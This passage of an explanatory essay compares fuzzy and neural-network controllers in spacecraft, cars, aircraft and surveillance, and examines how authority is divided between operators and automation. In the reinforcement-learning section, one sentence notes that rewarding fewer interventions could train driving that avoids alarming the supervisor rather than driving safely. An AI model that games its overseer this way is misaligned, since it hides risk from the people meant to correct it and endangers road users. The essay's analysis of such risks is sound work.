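| 7 | 26.27 | 20.58 | 21.7% |
| 8 | 159.91 | 122.26 | 23.5% |
| 13 | 24.22 | 23.31 | 3.8% |

The fuzzy controller used 18% less fuel in total, but 86% of the saving came from run 8, and in two of the five runs it used more. A larger version also controlled the spacecraft's path towards a target. It used 33 pounds of fuel and took 24 minutes to move the spacecraft from 400 feet away to 50 feet, but Lea and Jani don't report how a conventional controller performed on the same approach.

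They also simulated a Mars rover that used fuzzy rules to steer around boulders. It passed through a simple maze, but could get stuck if the only way out was backwards. It would reverse until the obstacle no longer seemed close, then drive forward and meet it again. The rover repeated these moves because its rules responded only to the current reading. Lea and Jani concluded that it needed a separate route planner.

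In *Using Fuzzy Control for Modeling the Control Behaviour of a Human Pilot*, Gestwa, of the German Aerospace Center, wanted to imitate one particular test pilot. An aircraft landing on instruments follows a glide slope, a radio signal that marks the correct angle of descent. In a simulator, the pilot had to follow a glide slope that moved six times in about eight minutes. Gestwa used the pilot's comments and a questionnaire to narrow what the pilot watched to four readings: how far he was from the glide slope and from his target speed, and how quickly each was changing. Gestwa started with a single rule, let the fuzzy pilot fly until it met a situation that no rule covered, then stopped the run and added another rule. This method finds missing rules efficiently, but only those that the test flight needs.

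The fuzzy pilot kept to the glide slope about as steadily as the human pilot did, with a standard deviation of 0.101 compared with 0.094 to 0.106 in his three runs. Its stick movements matched his less closely, with a standard deviation of 0.102 compared with 0.136 to 0.147, because he made short, jerky inputs and the model made weak, long ones. Gestwa says the model's stick movements fall within the pilot's natural range, but his own figures contradict this. He suggests using such a model to detect changes in workload, since a pilot under strain might depart from his usual pattern.

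In the 1990s, Sugeno's group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology used fuzzy control to fly a small unmanned helicopter that carried out simple commands such as "hover".

ALPHA, a fuzzy program for air combat, became famous for its results in a simulator. Nicholas Ernest developed it with colleagues including Kelly Cohen of the University of Cincinnati. They tuned its rules with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps the best. In 2016, the university announced that Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, had repeatedly lost to ALPHA in simulated combat without scoring a kill. The claim came from a developer's own university, and one expert's defeats in a simulator don't show how the program would perform with real sensors.

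*Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances* (Henry, Tsai and Cohen, 2026) simulates an unmanned aircraft taking off among birds and other traffic. A conventional optimiser calculates the path. Fuzzy rules determine how much room to leave around each obstacle and whether to recalculate the path because of it. Another aircraft gets a radius of 5,556 metres, or three nautical miles, based on European separation rules. A small flock of birds gets 100 metres plus two and a half times its size.

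The study assumes a perfect radar that detects every obstacle and measures its position and speed without error. An aircraft approaching at 100 m/s crosses the 5,556-metre margin in 56 seconds, so detecting it ten seconds late would use up a kilometre. The two to three seconds needed for each calculation would use up another 200 to 300 metres. Even with perfect radar, the simulation did not show successful avoidance, because the optimiser's penalty for entering an obstacle's zone stayed at zero and the aircraft flew the same path however the obstacles moved. Henry and colleagues blame an incompatibility between two software packages, but they had not yet confirmed this by going back to older versions.

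Henry and colleagues chose fuzzy rules partly because people can read them and trace them to regulations, which is probably the best argument for fuzzy control in aviation. The rules still need careful checking. As published, the urgency formulas for a medium distance add half the distance to the score, so within that band a more distant obstacle counts as more urgent. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for triggering a new calculation also need refinement, because their output does not rise and fall consistently.

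There is no well-known case of an aviation authority certifying a fuzzy flight controller for passenger aircraft. In the early 1990s, Lea and Jani conceded that engineers had not yet clearly defined criteria such as stability for fuzzy control. That objection has weakened, at least for Takagi-Sugeno rules, but a certifier would still want evidence from outside a simulator.

### Tracking targets, ranking threats and filtering alarms

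Lea and Jani also describe a controller that turns a camera to follow a moving object in space. Its rules set the speed of the pan and tilt motors based on how far the camera has to turn, how fast it can turn and how far away the object is. The aim is to keep the object between pixels 240 and 270, both horizontally and vertically. In one of seven simulated tests, the object started at 240 horizontally and 280 vertically, so the camera tilted until the vertical reading dropped below 270. It then panned through almost a full circle as the object passed.

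Across the tests, the object stayed in the central zone most of the time. In the example, it drifted as far as 224 and 275 vertically. In another test, the camera responded too slowly, though the object never left the area the rules defined as at least partly central. Lea and Jani considered fuzzy control much better suited to this job than conventional methods, but they published no conventional results for comparison. Fuzzy controllers were also sold in consumer cameras, and Lea and Jani reported that a 13-rule autofocus system for Canon cut focusing time by 20%.

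Radar tracking has a similar difficulty. The standard method, a Kalman filter, predicts an aircraft's position and then moves that prediction part of the way towards the latest measurement. If the aircraft turns sharply, the prediction lags behind. A fuzzy tracker can add a rule such as "if the error is large and growing, rely more on the measurement". Suppose the prediction is 1,000 metres and the radar measures 1,060. Moving 30% of the way gives an estimate of 1,018 metres. If the rules raise the share to 80%, the estimate becomes 1,048. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a fuzzy tracker beat a standard Kalman filter on aircraft that accelerated unevenly and turned suddenly. Those conditions favour a fuzzy tracker most. In steady flight, relying more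 on each measurement would mainly let in more noise.

The urgency rules in the take-off study are a simple form of threat ranking. A distant object moving away scores 0, while one closing fast scores 2. An operator with dozens of objects on a screen could look at the highest scores first. But a ranking based only on distance and closing speed would put an airliner on a normal approach above a slow boat the operator has good reason to suspect.

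An alarm filter has to combine several weak signs. In *Fuzzy Systems for Simulating Human-Like Reasoning and Control*, Quaranta (1995) compares two ways of doing this when several rules support the same conclusion. The system can take the strongest rule or add the strengths together, up to a limit of 1. She recommends adding for tasks such as risk assessment, where evidence builds up. Suppose a camera watches a fence, and an alarm sounds at 0.5. One rule responds to an object near the fence with strength 0.3, and another to slow movement with strength 0.4. Taking the strongest gives 0.4 and no alarm, while adding gives 0.7 and an alarm. Adding would catch a cautious intruder, but it would also sound the alarm for a swaying branch that triggers both rules, and a guard who gets too many false alarms may stop checking them.

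Noroozi and colleagues tested a fuzzy classifier on surveillance data, the positions that 1,094 aircraft broadcast on their way into Doha in 2024. The classifier graded how closely each flight kept to a continuous descent, which saves fuel and reduces noise. Conventional machine learning methods first ranked 29 possible predictors, and the fuzzy classifier used the top three: the average descent rate, the number of descent segments and the average change of heading. Like the other methods, it was more than 90% accurate, and it produced if-then rules that people could read. Noroozi and colleagues suggest that it could support real-time advice, but an air traffic controller would need that advice during the descent, before the final values of the three predictors were available.

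## How trained neural networks drive, fly and watch

A neural network could also have graded the descents into Doha, but it would have contained only a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and no rules to read.

### From pixels to a command

A camera image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each unit in the first layer takes a small patch of the grid, multiplies every value by a weight, adds the results and passes on the total if it is above zero. Suppose a patch has three pixels, two of dark road at 0.2 and one of white lane marking at 0.9. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the total is −0.2 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.7. On plain road, where all three pixels read 0.2, the total is zero, so this unit responds to edges. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns. The last layer's output might be a label, a steering angle or a path written as a list of points.

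### Modular and end-to-end designs

Most self-driving cars used to have a modular design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as a series of separate programs. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where they will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Some of these programs may be neural networks and others fixed formulas. After a bad stop, an engineer can check what each program passed to the next.

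Mistakes also pass from one stage to the next, a weakness that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls error propagation. For example, if perception labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, prediction might assign her a speed of 1.5 m/s when she is riding at 6 m/s. After three seconds she has travelled 18 metres instead of the predicted 4.5, and the planner may have chosen a path through her actual position.

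An end-to-end design uses one network to turn sensor data into a driving path, or even into steering and acceleration. Developers train the network as a whole, so an error in the final path changes weights all the way back to the first layer. In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA showed that such a network could steer on simple roads from camera images alone. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla went much further in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which drives while the person at the wheel supervises. In that version, one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez suspect that the latest version may combine several models.

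Nebot and Berrio Perez believe that end-to-end systems have begun to outperform modular ones, but their comparison of Tesla's and Waymo's taxis in Austin, Texas, includes no crash or intervention figures. Waymo disagrees with a purely end-to-end design. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, as Tesla does in expressing confidence in the design.

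### Learning from human drivers

Imitation learning fits the network to recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment i, the developers have the sensor data s_i and the driver's action a_i, such as a steering angle. The network, with weights θ, calculates its own action π_θ(s_i). A common loss function, the number that training tries to make small, is the average squared difference between the two:

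L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (a_i − π_θ(s_i))².

If a driver steered 2, 0 and 4 degrees at three moments and the network's outputs were 3, 0 and 2, the loss would be (1 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.67. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

A network trained to minimise squared error can steer into the same box that the fuzzy controller hit. If half the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left and half steered 10 degrees right, steering 10 degrees to either side gives an average squared error of (0 + 400) / 2 = 200, while going straight gives 100, so training favours going straight. Newer networks can avoid this by generating several complete paths, which keeps left and right as separate options.

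The recordings also contain few examples of drivers recovering from mistakes. If the network's small errors carry the car towards the kerb, the car reaches positions that good drivers were rarely in, and the network's next outputs are likely to be worse. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that examples of rare events are scarce too, and that drivers may react to these events inconsistently.

### Learning by trial in simulation

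Reinforcement learning lets the network try actions, usually in a simulator, and scores the results. The aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over many possible runs, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Someone has to choose the rewards. Suppose pulling out into a gap in traffic earns 2 points for saving time but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, the expected loss is 1 point, and training favours pulling out. If the penalty is 5,000 points, the expected loss is 5 points, and training favours waiting. A driver who would have waited may come into conflict with a controller that works exactly as its developers trained it. Nebot and Berrio Perez also list a reduced need for intervention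 among the possible rewards. That could favour driving that doesn't alarm the supervisor, even when another way of driving would be safer.

Replays of recorded traffic are poor training for a self-driving car because the other cars don't react to it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore recommends simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts. Waymo also uses a generative model to create images from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, of situations such as a vehicle coming the wrong way (Waymo, 2026).

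Waymo uses another trained program, the Critic, to judge the driving, so that the driving network doesn't evaluate itself. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving network, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. All three might therefore share any blind spot in that model.

### What the network decides in a car

Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a human driver. Their design lies between modular and end-to-end. Waymo trains the whole network together, but the network also outputs a list of objects and a map of the road that other software can check. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower part, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, turning round is the better choice even if the lane is clear. A final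 part predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Each taxi runs a smaller network that Waymo trained to imitate a larger one.

The network therefore identifies what is on the road, predicts what will happen next and plans where the car should go. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it is only partly conventional software. It may also not be fully independent, because the part of the network that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If that part failed to detect a pedestrian, those signals might omit her too. Waymo does not specify in either account what kind of software turns an approved path into steering and braking.

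The software that NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car on sale to the public, shows the division more clearly. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs alongside it. NVIDIA says the stack duplicates the sensing, planning and execution so that it can check the network. The car also has a human driver, who can disagree with either system.

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

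The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified to test new flight software. In December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, loaded trained controllers into it, as DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports. In September 2023, the X-62A flew its first mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies one of the controllers flown as a liquid time-constant network, a type whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input.

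A neural network can fly the X-62A by choosing the maneuver and leaving conventional code to move the control surfaces. In a simulation of the aircraft, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a network trained by reinforcement learning to command the throttle, roll rate and load factor (lift divided by weight). A level turn at a bank of 60 degrees, for example, requires a load factor of 1/cos 60° = 2. On the real aircraft, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), Lockheed Martin's software converts the commanded load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of flight control work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Singletary and colleagues had a human pilot give the commands in their own flight tests, which tried out a runtime monitor.

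Two safety pilots were aboard for the dogfights and could disengage the network. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, and that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were head-on, the pilots had only about 1.1 seconds to disengage the network before a collision. Kohler doesn't say whether they ever disengaged it on other flights.

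In April 2026, the X-62A's AI had to find its target with the aircraft's own sensor, a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. The earlier dogfighting networks did not have to do this. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, with a live T-38 jet as the target. The company doesn't specify the type of model or the number of any failed attempts. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) notes that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin announced the results only in August. Flights in a parallel programme tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DARPA has since helped put AI controllers into standard F-16s without changing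 the jets' core software.

Researchers have also trained networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where the output may be an instruction to a pilot instead of a movement of the aircraft.

### How a camera system scores a face

London's Metropolitan Police has used software from the Japanese company NEC to compare faces on street cameras with a watchlist. In such a system, one network finds the faces in the image and another converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the second network on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates.

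The rest can be conventional code. It compares the new template a with a stored template b, often by cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity score s is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If someone has set the alert threshold at 0.6, the system raises an alert. The network determines how similar the faces appear, a fixed rule compares s with the threshold to trigger alerts, and a police officer decides whether to stop anyone. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts without any change to the network. The number of false alerts depends on the images, the people and the size of the watchlist.

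### What changes for the operator

An engineer could, in principle, tell the driver of a car with a fuzzy gearbox which rule made it change down. Engineers can't explain a neural network's output this way, because although they can inspect every weight, a weight of 0.37 in the ninth layer has no meaning on its own. They also can't work out every output in advance, as they could for the fuzzy brake controller with its two readings, because there are too many possible inputs. Even an image of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

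Many networks attach a confidence score to their output, and it can be badly wrong. A network that labels objects usually turns its raw scores z into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j).

Suppose the only labels are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", and a kangaroo hops into the road. If the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0, the network labels it a pedestrian with 94% confidence, because the percentages have to add up to 100 and there is no label for "none of these". Even if such scores have proved accurate on familiar scenes, they may not be accurate on unfamiliar ones. The face score of 0.96 isn't a probability, although it looks like one on a screen.

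A software update can make an operator's experience out of date. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, while Breaking Defense (2024) reports only that revisions sometimes took as little as a day. Test pilots expect such changes and are briefed on them. A car owner may get an update overnight and find that the car now pulls into gaps it used to let pass. Updating a fuzzy controller can also surprise its operator, but an engineer who moves the curve for "short" knows which distances the change will affect. Retraining a network to handle roadworks better changes weights that it also uses everywhere else, so its behaviour there may change too.

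Errors on inputs outside the training data cause some of the oddest conflicts. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit. A driver would still see a stop sign, and the camera works perfectly, so the conflict is purely one of interpretation. Other networks failed to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side or a lane marking partly under snow.

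Cummings argues that collecting more examples can't solve this, because networks build up from details and lack the expectations that let a person fill in what is missing. In 2021 she thought such systems would be unable to negotiate with other drivers in ambiguous situations for the foreseeable future. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles and its use of a language-trained model to interpret a police officer's hand signals are evidence against the stronger versions of that view. But Waymo concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning, and the more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes is the company's own claim. Cummings still seems right on the narrower point that a good demonstration on familiar roads reveals little about performance on unfamiliar ones.

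### Describing a network with fuzzy rules

Engineers can also fit readable rules to a network without access to its weights. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) describes a method that generates sample situations, feeds each one to the controller and records its command. The method then adjusts a set of Takagi-Sugeno rules until they give nearly the same commands. The rules can cover every situation or only those close to one that puzzles the operator.

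Rules that match a controller at one moment may still produce different behaviour over time, because each command changes the next reading. Yin and colleagues found this with a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart. Rules fitted around a single starting position had a typical error of 5 in the force on the cart, while rules fitted to the whole range had an error of 103. Yet when each set controlled the pendulum, the local rules followed the original motion slightly less well, with a tilt error of 0.025 compared with 0.023, because the pendulum soon moved away from the positions they were fitted to. Further training that included the whole range, and then the motion itself, cut the error to 0.001. The pendulum's original controller was already fuzzy, so fuzzy rules ought to fit it well, which makes the result less impressive than it looks.

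The harder test used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, whose network had learned by reinforcement to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. Yin and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for rules no better than always guessing the average. On four maps, their fuzzy rules scored 0.74 to 0.80, while LIME, a widely used method that fits a straight-line formula, scored 0.24 to 0.29. Their method also did best at identifying which readings mattered most, but it led by only 0.003 on one map in one test of whether it ranked them correctly.

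Even the best fit left a fifth of the variation in the robot's turning unexplained. The rules also described only how hard the robot turned, measured as the absolute difference between its wheel speeds, so an operator could learn from them that it turns hard near an obstacle, but not whether it turns left or right.

To make the rules readable, Yin and colleagues also reduced the network's 14 input numbers to five features, including the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The rules therefore could not show when the network was reacting to an obstacle further away. With three words to describe each feature and one rule for each combination, five features need 243 rules (3⁵), and the original 14 numbers would need nearly 4.8 million. To use the method on camera images, someone would first have to choose a few meaningful features, and the network may not use the same ones.

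Yin and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, summarise the pendulum's rules in a paragraph so that users would not have to read the long list. They also tested five small language models on 1,000 requests, and these correctly identified whether the user wanted a general or a local explanation 94.5% to 100% of the time. The test did not measure whether the explanations helped. The case studies used simulated users, not real drivers, pilots or guards. Anyone relying on the rules would need a new set after every software update, because the old rules would describe the previous controller.

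## How a system settles whose command takes effect

An operator can understand a controller's command and still want a different one. Suppose a driver brakes at 10% while the fuzzy braking controller commands 35%, as it did for a gap of 30 metres. If the driver's pedal cancels the controller's command, the car brakes at 10%. If the controller enforces a minimum of 20%, the car brakes at 20%. If the car blends the two commands and gives the controller a share of 0.6, it brakes at 25%, and if the controller takes over completely, it brakes at 35%. The driver, sensors and rules are the same in every case, so the results differ only because authority is divided differently, and designers usually decide that division long before the car is driven.

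### Cancelling the controller

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, describes an everyday case in *権限共有と権限委譲* (2018). A driver is following another car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the gap steady, when a car in the next lane seems about to move in. The cruise control could handle this, but the driver wants to make room. He switches it off, lets the other car in, adjusts the gap and switches it on again. Inagaki calls this trading of authority, because a task passes from one party to the other. The driver preferred a different response from the controller's, though neither was wrong, and the conflict ended as soon as he acted.

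Designers have to choose how strong an operator's action must be to override the controller, and when the controller may resume. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology in which drivers gained full control of the steering by applying a torque above 0.2 newton metres. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that takes a force of about 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. Once the driver had stayed below this threshold for more than a second, the controller's torque gradually returned.

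Such a low threshold lets drivers override the controller with little force, but a hand resting heavily on the wheel might cancel it by accident. The one-second rule is also risky. If a driver steers away from danger and then relaxes her grip, the controller starts steering again after one second, possibly back towards the path she had just left. At 50 km/h, the speed in the simulator, the car travels 14 metres in that second.

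### Limiting the operator

In envelope protection, the controller restricts the pilot. Airbus and Boeing have both built it into fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. Both use conventional automation for this, but they give the pilot different amounts of authority.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed a load factor of 2.5, however far the pilot moves the stick. These two limits nearly coincide in a level turn, since a 67-degree bank needs a load factor of about 2.6. The computers also stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall.

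Boeing uses soft limits on the 777, which make a command harder to give without making it impossible. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but a pilot who pushes harder can hold the steeper bank. The control column also becomes heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall.

The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot doesn't have to judge them. If a mountain appears out of the cloud, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and rely on the computers to prevent a stall. When an A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators found that this protection had let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. They also found that the flight software had weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water, so the landing partly supports both sides of the argument.

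Boeing's soft limits allow for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 with neither form of protection fell about 30,000 feet before its crew recovered, at a load factor of around 5, twice what an A320 would have allowed. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived. Defenders of soft limits can cite this recovery, but hard limits might have prevented the dive. Accident rates are unlikely to show which approach is safer, because the two companies' aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training.

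A hard limit also depends on the sensors behind it. Airbus aircraft switch to modes with fewer protections when the computers detect certain failures, but an undetected false reading can set a limit in the wrong place. A manufacturer's general philosophy on pilot authority also does not guarantee how each function will behave. On Boeing's 737 MAX, conventional software repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands.

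### Blending the two commands

Blending gives both parties a share of the final command:

u = (1 − α)·u_operator + α·u_controller.

Here α is the controller's share, from 0 to 1. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, write the same formula with λ for the human's share, so λ = 1 − α. In the braking example,

u = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 35 = 4 + 21 = 25%.

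Neither the driver nor the controller commanded 25%. The formula also limits what the driver can do next. If she lifts her foot off the pedal while the controller stays at 35%, the car still brakes at 21%. It is more dangerous if the controller misses an obstacle and commands 0%, because pressing the pedal all the way then gives only 40% and the driver can't make an emergency stop.

In steering, a compromise can also be worse than either command. If the driver and the controller have equal shares and one swerves left while the other swerves right, their commands cancel out and the car hits the obstacle. The same thing happened when a fuzzy controller averaged two contradictory rules.

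Each party may also push harder to cancel out the other. Suppose the driver wants to go straight while the controller aims for 10 degrees left, again with equal shares. The first blend is 5 degrees left. The driver steers 10 degrees right to bring the blend back to straight. To get its 10 degrees left, the controller must now command 30 degrees left, and the driver then needs 30 degrees right. Each party's command grows by another 20 degrees every round until one of them reaches its steering limit. Wang and colleagues review designs that treat this as a two-player game in which each player chooses the best response to the other. If the calculation also includes a penalty for effort, the commands settle at a compromise.

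### Force feedback through the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a car combines the two commands at the steering wheel, using a motor that applies torque to the same shaft as the driver's hands. If the driver applies 3 newton metres to the left and the motor applies 2 to the right, the net torque is 1 newton metre to the left, before friction and tyre forces. The driver feels the motor's opposition and can overpower it if the designer keeps the motor weaker than her arms. The motor's maximum torque therefore determines how control is divided between them.

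A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres, so its software can blend the driver's command with the controller's after the driver has turned the wheel. If α, the controller's weight in the blend, is 0.6 and the controller is commanding straight ahead, a driver who turns the wheel far enough for 10 degrees at the tyres gets only 4. Unless the designer adds some feedback, the driver may not know why the car is turning less than she asked.

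Some evidence suggests that force feedback helps drivers. According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), Mulder and Abbink (2011) compared it with manual steering when drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. Drivers collided in 15.2% of attempts with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual steering. *Buzz Buzz* also describes an experiment by Tsoi and colleagues (2010) in which force feedback improved lane keeping during lane changes. Drivers needed more torque to start the lane change, but they felt comfortable and in control.

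George and colleagues studied what happens when the controller is wrong. Each of their 24 drivers made eight automated runs along a rural road with slower vehicles to overtake and oncoming traffic. Four runs used haptic shared control, and in the other four a light touch cancelled the controller. The drivers could steer but not brake or accelerate. The controller was conventional automation that followed a recorded path. In every automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

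The more the driver's and controller's torques opposed each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. They disliked it when the wheel resisted them but welcomed gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go. These results, which George and colleagues treat as preliminary, come from people aged 23 to 36 at one university who knew beforehand that the automation might cause a collision. The experiment also left out features that a better design would have, such as warnings, so it can't show which arrangement would work best in a production car.

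### Changing the shares while driving

Many designs adjust α from moment to moment, because a fixed value suits neither a sleepy driver nor a faulty controller. The simplest version that Wang and colleagues describe divides driving into safe, intermediate and dangerous conditions. The driver has full authority in safe conditions, the controller has it in dangerous conditions, and the two share it in intermediate ones.

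Other designs change the shares smoothly. Suppose a camera rates the driver's drowsiness d from 0 to 10. A designer could set her share to

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(d − 5)).

She would have 88% of the authority at a drowsiness of 3, 50% at 5 and 12% at 7. Wang and colleagues print a similar formula, but its denominator has a minus sign, so it can never give a share between 0 and 1. The minus sign may be a misprint, although they also warn that the denominator can change sign, which could not happen with a plus.

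Drowsiness is only part of the problem, because an overloaded driver may need help as much as a bored one. Some designers therefore use a U-shaped curve that gives more assistance at both extremes. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) instead proposes judging whether the driver or the controller is taking the initiative and whether their intentions agree. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes simulations in which the controller yields if the driver's steering is enough to avoid an obstacle and intervenes if it isn't. That controller may be unable to distinguish a driver who is late from one who has chosen to wait.

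Most of these methods assume that the controller is the more reliable party. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, reverse this assumption. Their software predicts where the controller's possibly faulty commands would take the car in the next half-second. It then calculates a sideways risk from the predicted distance r, in metres, to the edge of the safe area. Close to the edge,

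risk = e^(−r²).

A metre from the edge, the risk is 0.37, and at half a metre it is 0.78. As the risk rises, the software lowers the controller's maximum share of control. Huang and colleagues report that, in their tests, this compensated well for faults. But the safe area comes from the car's own sensors, so a sensor that misses a lorry could make both the command and the risk estimate wrong. The driver also has to be ready. At 100 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in half a second, and a driver who isn't already holding the wheel may need more than half a second to respond.

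Adapting α can't help if the driver and the controller are both unfit. α should be higher when the driver is drowsy and lower when the controller is faulty, so if both happen together, no value is safe and the car needs another way to slow down and stop.

### When the safety limits drift

An adaptive system can also adapt to its own errors. Suppose a car's software lets the controller steer freely as long as the car stays within a metre of its average position over the last five seconds. A fault makes the car drift to the right at 10 cm per second. The average follows 25 cm behind, so the car can cross a 3.5-metre lane in 35 seconds without breaking the limit. If the software measured the distance from the lane markings instead, it would detect the drift.

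Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, found a version of this flaw in a method they had published a year earlier. The method limits a controller's assistance to keep the pilot's workload between an upper and a lower bound. They define workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. The earlier method calculated the bounds from the actual flight, which the controller was already influencing. When faulty assistance changed the flight, the bounds shifted too, so the software kept accepting that assistance.

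Their solution is to simulate the pilot and aircraft with no assistance. The software calculates the workload bounds from this simulation and keeps the real aircraft close to it. Switching the controller off always satisfies the limits, so the software always has a permitted command. Uzun and Yildiz tested this on a simulated F-16 whose pilot was following a changing pitch angle. The table shows how much the typical tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

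| Assistance | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits removed most of the harm from every fault, but they also removed more than half the benefit of normal assistance. The test favoured the method because the "pilot" was a formula and the unassisted copy used the same formula. A real pilot would differ from the copy, and more so when tired or startled. The software also needs the pilot's target pitch angle, which is easy to determine in a tracking test but much harder when a pilot suddenly changes her mind.

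### Taking over for a moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, does not take control from the pilot until a crash is almost certain. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed this conventional automation for the F-16. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The manoeuvre starts automatically, but the pilot can override it.

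The system intervenes late, which keeps conflicts with pilots rare. If an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second with its wings level, and the 5 g pull begins at once and the speed stays constant, the aircraft loses about 450 metres before it levels off. Starting the pull a second earlier would leave a margin of almost 180 metres, but it would also interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves, perhaps during an attack. The Air Force chose the smaller margin, and according to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when it has to prevent a collision with the ground.

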